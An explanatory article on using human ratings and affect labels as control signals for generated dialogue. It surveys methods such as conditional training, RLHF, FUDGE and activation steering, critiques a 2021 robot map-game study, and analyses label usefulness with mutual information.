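# Ratings and Affect Labels as Control Signals for Generated Dialogue

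## Ratings, affect labels and control signals

A control signal is information that a person or program adds to a language model's input to set a property of the output. In dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people, the property is often social, such as how polite, ordinary or offensive a reply is, or what emotional tone it has. The signal can be a number ("offensiveness: 1"), a tag ("polite") or the name of a mood ("excited"). Researchers call the emotional tone of a line its affect, and a label for that tone an affect label.

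Many of these signals begin as ratings that people give to lines of dialogue. Developers usually collect the ratings to compare two systems and then don't use them again. Nyberg, Manuvinakurike and Paetzel-Prüsmann (2021), in *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*, thought this wasteful. They worked on a robot that plays a geography game with people and suggested, among other things, putting scores for typicality or offensiveness into the model's input.

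### How a model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

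$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The model's choice usually involves chance. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where a good model puts most of the probability on Canberra but some on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities. Two runs on the same input can therefore give different replies, so a difference between two replies does not prove that a label caused it.

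For a dialogue model, the input is the conversation so far, often with a description of the situation, and the reply is the continuation. A control signal $c$ is added to that input, so each factor in the product becomes $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$. The formula doesn't require $c$ to have any effect, since a model that gave the same probabilities for every value of $c$ would still satisfy it.

The probabilities come from training. An algorithm processes a large body of text in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that came next in the text become a little more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific set of texts, such as the dialogue of a single game. In conditional training, each text comes with a label or score, and the developer hopes that the model learns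 how the labels or scores relate to the texts. Someone can then choose the label at run time, when the finished model is in use.

### What people rate

Typicality is how ordinary and expected raters find a line in a given situation, and offensiveness is how offensive they find it in context. In the robot study, raters scored both on five-point scales and scored affect on a scale from −4 (extremely frustrated) through 0 (indifferent) to +4 (extremely excited). Many other studies replace human offensiveness ratings with a toxicity score, an automatic classifier's estimate of how rude, hateful or abusive a text is.

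These properties can come apart. Suppose that a robot and a person are searching a map together, and time runs out before the person finds Portugal. Here is one invented remark in four versions:

| | Kind | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Bad luck. We'll find it next time." | "You're useless at this. Look harder next time." |
| Odd | "Portugal was feeling shy. It will come out for you next time." | "A damp sock would have found Portugal. Bring one next time." |

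A developer who asks only for high typicality may still get "You're useless at this", which an irritated teammate might be expected to say. Asking only for low offensiveness still allows atypical lines, such as the shy Portugal example. A typical line also isn't necessarily good or true. "I don't know" is a very ordinary reply, but a robot that gave it to every question would be a poor conversation partner.

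Affect is distinct from what either scale measures. "Ha! You missed it again!" is excited and rude, while "The country was Portugal" is flat and harmless. Still, an impatient robot will probably offend more often than an indifferent one, so using a label to control one property may also cause an unrequested change in another, usually called a side effect.

### The tone in the input and the tone readers find

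Designated affect is the emotional tone that the input specifies. Perceived affect is the tone that readers, or a classifier standing in for them, find in the output. Between the two there is a text, and things can go wrong on either side of it. The model may produce a line that doesn't carry the tone at all. Or the line carries it and readers miss it: "Nice work" after a lost round could be sarcasm or encouragement. (Neither notion implies that the model feels anything.)

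Politeness in translation makes the gap easy to measure. German has a familiar and a polite word for "you" but English has only one, so a program translating from English to German has to guess. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, trained a system on film subtitles with a one-token politeness tag at the end of some of the English sentences, and let the user choose the tag at run time. They translated 2,000 sentences containing "you" and labelled the results with an automatic check of German pronouns and verb forms. Without a tag, 351 translations were polite. The polite tag raised that to 1,728, and the informal tag cut it to 28. But "You foolish boy" came out in the familiar form whichever tag the input carried, because its wording so strongly implied familiarity.

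Researchers can use a rule to find German pronouns, but not excitement or impatience, so a study of affect has to rely on readers or a trained classifier, and both make mistakes.

The same distinction matters for training data. The label on a line of dialogue may be the tone its author was told to express or the tone other people later found in it. If authors often missed the assigned tone, a model trained on the assigned labels learns a weak connection between label and wording, since many of its "impatient" examples don't sound impatient.

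### Six uses of a rating

Suppose raters give the damp-sock line an offensiveness of 4 out of 5. A developer can use that rating as a filter, an auxiliary objective, a reward, an input or a guide during decoding, or use it to find a direction inside the model. This choice determines what the user can still change at run time.

The simplest method is a filter. The developer deletes every line that scores above some limit, so the model never learns from those lines. An auxiliary objective is a second training task in which the model learns to predict a line's rating as well as produce the line, and errors on both tasks adjust largely the same parameters. Nyberg and colleagues did this with their affect ratings. With a reward, the model first writes its own replies, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. This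 last method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has been a standard step in building chatbots. Developers apply all three methods before anyone uses the model, and the methods leave nothing to adjust afterwards. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) criticises RLHF for this and points out that a low score is sometimes desirable, as when a game designer wants a convincingly toxic character.

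When a rating is part of the input, the user can adjust it. During training, the damp-sock line is paired with "offensiveness: 4". At run time, the user can enter a 1 to try to get a gentler line. Dong and colleagues built a similar system, with scores such as "toxicity:0" and "humor:9" in the input.

Decoding is the step in which software turns the model's probabilities into words, and a rating can guide it without any change to the model. Abigail See, writing about the 2019 paper *What makes a good conversation?*, describes a simple version called weighted decoding. At each step, the software raises or lowers the probability of words that have a certain feature, by an amount the operator sets. This method needs no special training, but it has trouble controlling properties of the whole sentence, such as whether the reply asks a question. Setting the weight too high also ruins the text,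 as when one of See's chatbots listed "drinks, espresso, latte, tea".

A more refined version, called FUDGE, replaces the word feature with a model that predicts the property. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) gives the rule, with $a$ for the desired property:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto p(a \mid x_{1:i}) \cdot p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Suppose a reply so far reads "You were". The language model gives "useless" a probability of 0.3 and "close" a probability of 0.2. The predictor estimates that a reply beginning "You were useless" has a 0.1 chance of ending up inoffensive, against 0.9 for "You were close". The products are 0.03 and 0.18, so "close" is now six times as likely as "useless". The predictor has to judge how an unfinished sentence will turn out, so an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier, which scores finished sentences, is unsuitable. Another method, DExperts,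 adjusts the probabilities differently. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes it as combining one model trained on desirable text with another trained on undesirable text, and favouring tokens that are likely under the first model but not the second.

The last use of a rating is activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. If lines rated highly offensive and lines rated inoffensive produce activations that differ in a consistent way, the difference defines a direction, and the operator can add more or less of that direction while the model generates. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, report from experiments on more than a dozen models that styles, including emotional tone, correspond to such directions,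 and that editing the directions changes the style without further training.

How a user can adjust a control signal depends on their access to the model. Guiding the decoding requires the model's probabilities, and steering requires its activations. Someone who runs the model on their own machine has both, while someone using a commercial chatbot has only the input box and whatever menus the company provides.

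### From control codes to written instructions

The politeness tag of 2016 was an early case of text conditioned on a label. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a language model, CTRL, around the same idea. It had 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text, in which every sequence began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The labels came from existing structure, like the site a text came from or the stars on a review, so nobody had to write them by hand. The prompt "A knife" produced a story with a scream and a spider after the code Horror, and a satisfied customer's review after Reviews. Adding "Rating: 5.0" to the Reviews code produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL's high and low ratings as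 a ready-made control for positive and negative sentiment, to compare with its own method of steering a fixed model during generation. Special codes became much less necessary once models could follow instructions in ordinary language, because a user could ask for a warmer reply. Engadget reported that OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to its chatbot ChatGPT in December 2025.

ChatGPT's style settings bring back the adjustable scale, with words in place of numbers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists three positions, More, Default and Less, and explains them much as one would instruct a person. More warmth, for example, means sounding "more sincere and kind". Asked for tips on a job interview, the warm version opens with "You've got this", while the cool one starts with company research. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style. ChatGPT also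 offers whole personalities, and OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious replies may override or weaken the one a user has picked, much as "foolish boy" overrode the polite tag. One personality, Cynical, is meant to be sarcastic without being hostile. Because the two properties are closely related, this is much harder than just making replies sarcastic.

### Two questions

Showing that a score in the input controls the output takes more than showing that a stated affect changes it. An affect label has an effect if "impatient" and "excited" lead to reliably different replies in the same situation, even if the difference is small or unintended. A score gives control only if the property moves in the requested direction and by about the requested amount, without serious side effects. Moving the property too far or not far enough is miscalibration.

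In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested how well written instructions control the strength of a trait in generated text. They asked three open models of 11 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, for texts with a trait at each level from 0 to 4. A stronger model ranked the five texts by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers measured the correlation between its ranking and the requested order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For humour in stories, Gemma 3 scored 0.95, but this fell to 0.74 when the instruction also set a random level of persuasiveness. In the same test, Llama 3.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.33, and Qwen3 only from 0.92 to 0.88. Some requests had no visible effect on the order even when the instruction set only one trait; for example, Llama scored −0.02 for clarity in arguments.

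A number in the instruction can work very well for one trait and model but have no effect for another. Even a perfect correlation would not rule out miscalibration, because five stories can be in the right order of funniness even if none of them is funny.

Published claims of control also deserve some suspicion. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested 12 systems for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, including CTRL, on shared datasets. For sentiment and topic, it averaged results from three classifiers, where the original papers had often relied on one. The results differed substantially from the published ones, and most were worse. Most of these systems date from 2023 or earlier, but the same measurement problem applies to newer models, because a lenient classifier will count almost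 any output as controlled.

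## The robot-game study that left the question open

At a workshop in April 2021, Nyberg and colleagues presented six language models that wrote lines for a robot in a map game. Every request to a model included an affect label, and people recruited online rated the lines for typicality, offensiveness and affect. Four of the models matched human writers on typicality. But the researchers didn't compare the lines by label, so their results don't show whether the labels "excited" and "impatient" led to different replies.

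### The game and its three moods

*Can you say more about the location?* (Paetzel and Manuvinakurike, 2019) describes the game, which was designed to teach geography. A human player sees one country highlighted on a world map and describes it to the robot. The robot's map has no names, so one player described South Sudan as two countries down from Egypt and shaped like a seahorse lying on its back. The pair has 600 seconds to collect points, and they chat before and after the game. In the early versions, a hidden person played the robot's part by choosing its remarks from a panel of buttons. The online version had 23 buttons, and some of its 48 players found their partner repetitive. One wrote, "The partner was robotic. It was not fun."

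So the robot needed more to say, and Nyberg and colleagues also wanted its mood to follow the game. It would encourage some players and tease others, shifting gradually with the team's results and the person's answers. They gave it three target affects, which were excited and encouraging, impatient and provocative, or indifferent. The plan works only if a label such as "impatient" changes the wording, because otherwise the player won't hear the change in mood.

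### Lines and ratings from the crowd

The training text came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers described 61 situations from the game and the chats around it, paired each one with all three affects, and collected 1,512 lines. That is about eight lines for each combination of situation and affect, which is very little for training a language model.

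They took the method, with a few changes, from *Expressing Coherent Personality with Incremental Acquisition of Multimodal Behaviors* (Mota, Paetzel and colleagues, 2018), which used it for a robot quiz host called William. One group of workers read a short story about the situation, with up to five earlier lines of conversation, and wrote the next line. Three other workers read the same story and rated the new lines from 0 to 5, and the software kept those with a high enough average. For William's own lines, the story described him as either optimistic or impatient. The judges approved 98.2% of the optimistic lines, 96.3% of the impatient ones, and 98.2% of lines written with no personality in mind.

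Then 23 people played against either the impatient or the optimistic version of William over four days. Those who played the impatient version rated him far less agreeable, with a median of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the optimistic one. William's voice and facial expressions also differed between the versions, so the gap can't be attributed to the words alone. The approval rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because the judges had just read a description of William's personality when they decided whether a line suited him.

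In *Incremental Acquisition and Reuse of Multimodal Affective Behaviors in a Conversational Agent*, Paetzel, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) dealt with that problem by hiding the target affect from the judges. Crowd workers wrote 1,740 lines for a robot choosing a souvenir for its boyfriend. Most of the writers got a target such as "slightly frustrated" or "extremely excited", and 30 other people judged the affect of each line. About 63% of the lines meant as excited and 65% of those meant as frustrated came across that way. Many of the misses came from the instruction "not at all excited", which writers apparently took as a request for frustration. Without the "not at all" lines, the success rate was 80%.

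Three hundred of the lines were written without a target affect. Writers who knew only that the robot was optimistic produced few mildly frustrated lines, while those given a target covered the full range, so the affect label mattered for human writers. Paetzel co-wrote both this study and the 2021 one, but the 2021 study does not compare language models' lines with and without an affect label.

Nyberg and colleagues had five workers rate each line in each of two stages. In the first stage, they judged how typical and how offensive the line was, or marked it as nonsense. In the second, they decided whether it was excited, frustrated or indifferent, and how strongly. Each task covered five lines and paid $0.15, so wages came to about 30 cents a line for both stages, or some $450 for the whole set. The low cost is part of the researchers' argument for using ratings in training.

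The software turned the affect answers into numbers from −4 to +4 and averaged them. Paetzel, Kennedy and colleagues had avoided averaging all the answers together, because frustration and excitement aren't opposite ends of one scale. They first checked which affect most raters had chosen, then averaged only those raters' scores. On the 2021 scale, a line that two people rate as extremely excited, two as extremely frustrated and one as indifferent gets a 0, the same as a line that all five rate as indifferent. A provocative line such as "Ha! You missed it again!" could easily split raters this way.

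### A larger set of conversations with a different kind of label

Because the game supplied so few lines, three of the six models were first trained on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations that Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. For each conversation, a worker chose an emotion from a few options, drawn from a set of 32, and described a time they had felt it. The worker then talked about the experience with a second worker, who saw neither the emotion word nor the description. In a conversation labelled "afraid", the speaker has been hearing strange noises around the house at night, and the listener says they are sorry and wish they could help.

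The label here describes how the speaker felt about something in the past, whereas in the map game it sets the tone that the robot should take now. A model that learned the label "afraid" from the listeners' replies would have learned to console people rather than to sound afraid. Nobody rated the replies for affect, so Nyberg and colleagues had to assume that the conversations matched their labels.

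Rashkin and colleagues used a classifier to predict the emotion in the input text and put the emotion word in front of it, as in "proud I finally got promoted!" This did not help the model that wrote its own replies. Raters gave it 3.16 out of 5 for empathy with the word and 3.25 without, a gap within the margin of error, and the model became worse at predicting what the human listeners had said. A larger system, which picked from existing replies, improved from 3.71 to 3.93. Training on emotion recognition as an extra task gave no consistent gain.

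These results don't settle much about the robot. The classifier had guessed "proud" from the conversation itself, so the label added little that the model couldn't already work out. The label in the robot study did add new information, because nobody could guess from the end of a game whether the robot was supposed to be excited or impatient.

### Six models and two extra tasks

Nyberg and colleagues started from GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and DialoGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on online conversations. Both had about 345 million parameters, which was small even in 2021. The researchers also made a version of DialoGPT, called the multi-task model, with two auxiliary objectives. They trained each of the three once on the game lines alone and once on EmpatheticDialogues followed by the game lines, producing six models in total.

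All six received the situation and the designated affect as input, and learned to predict the line that a person had written for them. For the multi-task model, training reduced a sum of three errors (leaving out any weights on the terms):

$$L = L_{\text{line}} + L_{\text{affect}} + L_{\text{choice}}$$

The first term is the error in predicting the words of the line. $L_{\text{affect}}$ is the error in estimating the average affect rating people gave the line. $L_{\text{choice}}$ is the error in picking out the real line when it is paired with a random line from another situation.

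The multi-task model therefore took the designated affect as input and learned to predict the perceived affect. This training teaches a model to recognise excitement in an existing line. That might help it write an excited line on request, but the model doesn't use the prediction when it generates dialogue.

The model's estimates became accurate, at least for strong moods. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On 242 test lines, the version trained on EmpatheticDialogues scored 0.96 for excited lines and 0.99 for frustrated ones, but only 0.29 for neutral lines, which were rare in the data. Even the high scores are ambiguous, because the input included the designated affect and the model may have got many answers from that label without relying on the wording.

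The researchers did not use the typicality and offensiveness ratings in training. They even kept the lines they had rejected for the robot as too odd or too offensive, reasoning that an offensive line still relates to its situation and that they had little data to spare.

### What the raters found

For the test, each model wrote five lines for each combination of six situations and three affects, which made 90 lines per model and 540 in all. Three of the situations were new to the models. The software drew each token at random from the 25 most probable ones, a setting the researchers chose partly because it gave the widest range of affect in a trial. 258 crowd workers rated the lines, this time also for how well they moved the conversation forward. The averages below combine the two training versions of each model.

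| | Typicality | Offensiveness | Moves conversation forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DialoGPT | 3.27 | 2.43 | 3.54 |
| DialoGPT | 2.76 | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| GPT-2 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Human writers | 3.4 | 1.9 | not rated |

The multi-task model does best in every column, and Nyberg and colleagues considered the approach a success. Their more detailed results suggest the typicality gain is narrower. All three models did about equally well when trained on game lines alone. Training on EmpatheticDialogues first made GPT-2 and the ordinary DialoGPT much worse, while the multi-task model stayed at about the same level. The auxiliary objectives therefore seem to have prevented the damage from that first step, but there is little sign that they helped without it.

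It is also unclear which objective provided the protection. The researchers credit the affect estimates, because the error on the choice between real and random lines shrank quickly and so had less influence later in training. If anything, their accuracy figures support crediting the choice task instead. The multi-task model picked the real line 82% of the time after training on EmpatheticDialogues but only 55% of the time after training on game lines alone, where chance is 50%. Its estimates for excited and frustrated lines were about equally good in both versions. The model beat its rivals only in the version that had learned the choice task. Two training runs are too few to settle the question, and separating the effects of the two objectives would require training with one extra task at a time.

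All six models did significantly worse than the human writers on offensiveness. A manual check found no slurs. The worst-rated line began "I hope this game will be your last", which a nervous player could take as a death threat.

### Why the ratings can't show that the label works

The statistical analysis compared models and training sets but not designated affects, so every published affect result mixes lines that were supposed to sound excited, indifferent and impatient. In these mixed results, the multi-task model produced the widest range of affect. In its EmpatheticDialogues version, the lines that raters found excited had an average strength of 1.6 out of 4, and those they found frustrated averaged 1.5. The averages for human lines were 1.5 and 1.4.

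This sounds like control, but a model can produce a wide range of moods with no regard for the label. Suppose that two models write 90 lines each, 30 for each affect, and that raters sort them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Requested affect | Label works: excited / neutral / frustrated | Label has no effect: excited / neutral / frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 30 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
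| Indifferent | 0 / 30 / 0 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
| Impatient | 0 / 0 / 30 | 10 / 10 / 10 |
| All lines | 30 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 |

Someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell the two models apart.

A model in the right-hand column isn't far-fetched either. The training data had lines in all three moods for each situation, so a model that learned nothing about the label would still learn the mixture. With $s$ for the situation, $a$ for the affect and $x$ for the line, it would approximate

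$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, p(x \mid s, a)$$

Random sampling from this mixture gives a cheerful line on one run and an irritable one on the next.

Comparing the same situation under different labels would tell them apart. The test lines would have allowed this, since each model wrote for every situation under all three affects, but Nyberg and colleagues don't report the result. They also didn't test the models without a label, which would have shown the mood each model writes in by default.

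### One goodbye, three ratings

The paper's only example illustrates the difficulty. The game is over, the two have chatted for a while, and the excited robot has to say goodbye.

| Writer | Line | Affect | Typicality | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | "I've got to go. Goodbye." | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Multi-task model, game lines only | "Good to meet you, human. See you around." | −1.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
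| Multi-task model, EmpatheticDialogues first | "You did so well, you did so so well!" | +3.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The human writer missed the target completely, and lines like this one weaken the link between label and wording in the training data. The researchers don't report how many of the 1,512 lines came across as intended. If their writers did about as well as those in the souvenir study, around two thirds would have.

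The line from the model trained only on game lines drifted slightly towards frustration, perhaps because "human" sounds cold. The other model's line sounds excited but includes no goodbye. Raters also found its praise slightly more offensive than the two plain farewells, possibly because some of them suspected sarcasm.

The paper shows no impatient or indifferent version of this goodbye, so we can't tell whether the label produced the +3.4. The same model might have written an equally gushing goodbye when asked to be impatient, because plenty of training lines praise the player.

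### Rude on request

A third of the test lines were supposed to be provocative, so a model can get a worse offensiveness score by producing them as intended. Many of the lines that raters disliked accused the player of being lazy or bad at the game, which Nyberg and colleagues note is a sensible thing for an impatient, provocative robot to say.

Suppose a model follows its labels, and its excited and indifferent lines average 2.0 for offensiveness while its provocative lines average 3.2. With equal numbers of each kind, its overall average is 2.4. A model that writes only gentle lines, whatever the label, averages 2.0 and looks better.

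The multi-task model had the lowest offensiveness of the three, and its lines were also the most excited and encouraging on average. It may have been gentler in every mood, or it may have failed more often to sound impatient when it should have. Offensiveness scores for each designated affect would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper gives only overall averages. The designated affects can't explain the whole gap in offensiveness between models and people, because the human writers also had to be provocative and still averaged 1.9.

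### The proposal and what became of it

Nyberg and colleagues suggest two ways to make the robot less offensive. One is to delete the rejected lines from the training data. The other is to add typicality or offensiveness scores to the input, which might let a developer control these properties "like the affect might currently do". They don't claim that the affect label already works this way, and they recommend studying "to what extent the designated affect actually influences the actual output".

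The two remedies don't combine well. A model needs examples of offensive lines with high scores to learn what a low score means, and deleting the rejected lines removes many of those examples.

The proposed scores have one advantage over the affect label in that they come from people who read the finished line. If the researchers had used the affect ratings as input in the same way, the flat goodbye would have entered training with a 0, which is more accurate than the word "excited". They already had these ratings, since the multi-task model was trained to predict them.

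The researchers put all the generated lines and their scores on GitHub. If the files list the affect requested for each line, anyone can sort the ratings by label and compare them. The sample is small, with thirty lines per affect from each model across just six situations, but a strong effect would probably show. The researchers don't seem to have published such a comparison. *The Influence of Robot Personality on the Development of Uncanny Feelings*, from another 2021 project by Paetzel-Prüsmann, Perugia and Castellano, examines whether people get over their unease about a robot faster with some kinds of interaction than with others, which is a question about people rather than the label.

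## When a model has reason to use a label in its input

Training makes a language model better at predicting text, so the model learns to use a label only as far as the label helps it predict. For any set of labelled dialogue, we can therefore ask before training how much the labels help predict the lines. For the robot's 1,512 lines, this depends on how often the writers conveyed the affect they were assigned and on how much of the same information was already in the description of the situation.

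### The conditional model

Write $x$ for the context (the situation and the conversation so far), $y$ for the reply and $a$ for the label or score. A model with the label in its input estimates $p(y \mid x, a)$, the probability of each possible reply given both. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

$$p(y \mid x, a) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y)}{p(a \mid x)} \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y)$$

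Here $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely the reply is in this context when the label is unknown, and $p(a \mid x, y)$ is how likely that reply is to carry the label. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it only rescales the probabilities. FUDGE uses the same rule one token at a time.

The first factor limits how far a label can move the output. Suppose people say "Hurry up" in 10% of cases when a player is slow, and 60% of those lines carry the label "impatient". "I could have reached Portugal by boat" appears in 0.1% of cases and nearly always carries the label. The products are 0.06 and about 0.001, so a model asked for impatience should say "Hurry up" about 60 times as often. The most impatient remarks remain rare in its output because people rarely say them in that situation.

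Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built a training method called SteerLM 2.0 on this equation. The original SteerLM fine-tunes a model on replies paired with scores, and the researchers note that nothing in that procedure enforces the scores a user later requests. In SteerLM 2.0, one model estimates $p(y \mid x)$ and another, trained on human ratings, estimates $p(a \mid x, y)$. A third model, $Q$, learns to match the product of the two by minimising

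$$\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, a)\,\|\,Q(y \mid x, a)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over labels and contexts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, is zero when two distributions are identical. It grows when $Q$ gives too little probability to replies that $P$ favours.

Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so the researchers sampled ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts from an earlier version of the model, $Q'$, and gave each reply a weight:

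$$w_i = \frac{p(a \mid x, y_i)\, p(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid x, a)}$$

This example uses invented numbers for two sampled replies to a request for low offensiveness. The first reply has a 0.8 chance of receiving the requested score, a probability of 0.02 without a label and a probability of 0.04 under $Q'$, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.4. For the second reply, these numbers are 0.1, 0.04 and 0.04, so its weight is 0.1. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. At the start of training, the method compares them with equal shares of 0.5, so it makes the first reply more probable and the second less probable.

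This does push the model towards the requested scores, but Wang and colleagues concentrated on one set of scores: top marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and middling marks for complexity and verbosity, which they had found gave better replies than top marks for those two. When they measured general quality, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-part conversations, rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.28, but scores on two other tests of helpfulness did not improve. These tests don't show whether the scale works over its whole range, including low scores.

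### How much a label can lower the loss

A model's loss on a reply is $-\log_2 p(y)$, using whatever probability the model gave it, so a reply with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits. Even a perfect model has some loss, because people don't always say the same thing in the same situation. If the model sees only the context, the lowest average it can reach is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the reply that remains once the context is known. (Capital letters stand for quantities that vary across the training data.) If the model also sees the label, the floor drops to $H(Y \mid X, A)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

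$$I(Y; A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A)$$

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use this quantity to explain why training makes a model depend on a control signal. They show that the average loss of a model $p_\theta$ is

$$H(Y \mid X, A) + \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, a)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a)\big)$$

The first term is a property of the data, so training can reduce only the second. A model that gives the same probabilities for every label has an average loss per reply of at least $H(Y \mid X)$, which is $I(Y; A \mid X)$ above the minimum. It must use the label to remove this excess. When the mutual information is zero, a model can ignore the label without increasing its loss.

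Without a label, a model can still roughly infer what the label would have been. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next word, it has to estimate from the text so far which of the two the text comes from. If the text seems 70% likely to come from Wikipedia, the best prediction gives 70% of the weight to what usually comes next on Wikipedia and 30% to what usually comes next on Reddit. Whoever writes the context therefore controls this estimate, and a few Reddit-like sentences may be enough to make the model write like Reddit. When the input names the source, the model no longer needs the estimate. Similarly, a robot without an affect label might turn irritable because the player did, while a label could keep it cheerful.

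A guessed label is of little use for the same reason. If a program works out the label from the conversation alone, as with Rashkin and colleagues' emotion words, the mutual information between the label and the reply, given the conversation, is exactly zero.

### A test with artificial languages

Nobody knows the true entropy of human dialogue, but researchers can build artificial languages for which they know exactly what each label determines. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained models with labels for none, one, three or all five of the choices, leaving the labels blank in half the sequences. All the models predicted unlabelled test sequences about equally well, but the models trained with labels had a much lower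 loss when the labels were present.

Training with labels also had a cost. The researchers gave each model the start of a sequence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically:

| Labels in training | Success after 5 tokens | Success after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| Three choices | 7% | 88% |
| Five choices | 0% | 83% |

The models trained with more labels were worse at working out the grammar from a short opening. If dialogue models behave the same way, one that always had an affect label in training may do badly at the start of a conversation when the label is missing.

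*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness with real text, using web addresses as labels. A model trained only on text with addresses averaged 50.3 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the addresses were missing, against 55.7 for an ordinary model. Leaving the addresses out for the last tenth of training raised the average to 56.7. The average was the same when the researchers replaced each address with a random string, which fits the theory, because mutual information depends on how the labels sort the texts, not on their names. But the tests measured general ability, so they don't show that a random string would control the output as well as a readable address.

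### Authors who miss one time in five

Suppose a robot has two affects, excited and impatient. Each is the target for half of the lines, and the situation gives no hint of which. Authors write in the target tone 80% of the time and in the other tone the rest of the time. Suppose also that only a line's tone depends on the label.

Without the label, the tone is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With it, the uncertainty is

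$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

so the label carries about 0.28 bits. A perfectly trained model reproduces the authors' habits, including their mistakes. Asked for an impatient line, it writes an excited one 20% of the time, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

| Authors hit the intended tone | Information in the label | Misses by a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
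| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 20% |
| 65% | 0.07 bits | 35% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

The label's information falls much faster than its hit rate. At a hit rate of 65%, which is roughly how often the writers in the souvenir study succeeded, the label has lost 93% of its information.

Even 0.28 bits is small next to the rest of what the model has to predict. If an average reply takes 40 bits to encode, a model that ignores the label has a loss less than 1% above the best possible. A model trained on a large dataset would probably still learn to use the label, but a few lines per situation might not be enough. The information is also concentrated in a few words. Once a reply has begun "Oh, come on", the tone is clear and the label does almost nothing to help predict the rest.

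Suppose the situation says "The robot is tired of waiting and snaps at the player", and every line written for it has the label "impatient". The context already determines the label, so the label adds no information, however skilled the writers are. In general, $I(Y; A \mid X)$ can't exceed $H(A \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label once the context is known. The robot study avoided this problem by pairing each of its 61 situations with all three affects in equal numbers, so the label could carry up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

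### What the author was told and what the raters found

The 20% miss rate comes from using the instruction to the author as the label. If the developer instead uses perfectly reliable raters' verdicts on the finished lines, the label provides the full 1 bit of information and a perfect model never misses. Castillo and colleagues also use control signals that describe the finished text, computing them from the words the model is about to predict.

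Ratings contain errors too. If the rating matches the true tone 90% of the time, the label carries 0.53 bits, which is still nearly twice as much as the instruction. But a rating also reflects whatever else influenced the raters. If they tend to hear short lines as impatient, a model asked for impatience will write short lines.

Wang and colleagues' data shows that reliable scores can take a lot of work. They measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round, it was 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence. Clearer guidelines, at least three raters per reply and the removal of about half of all ratings raised these figures to 0.79 and 0.43. Discarding replies that raters disagree about makes the scores more consistent, but sarcasm and teasing, which an impatient, provocative robot needs,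 would be among the first things removed.
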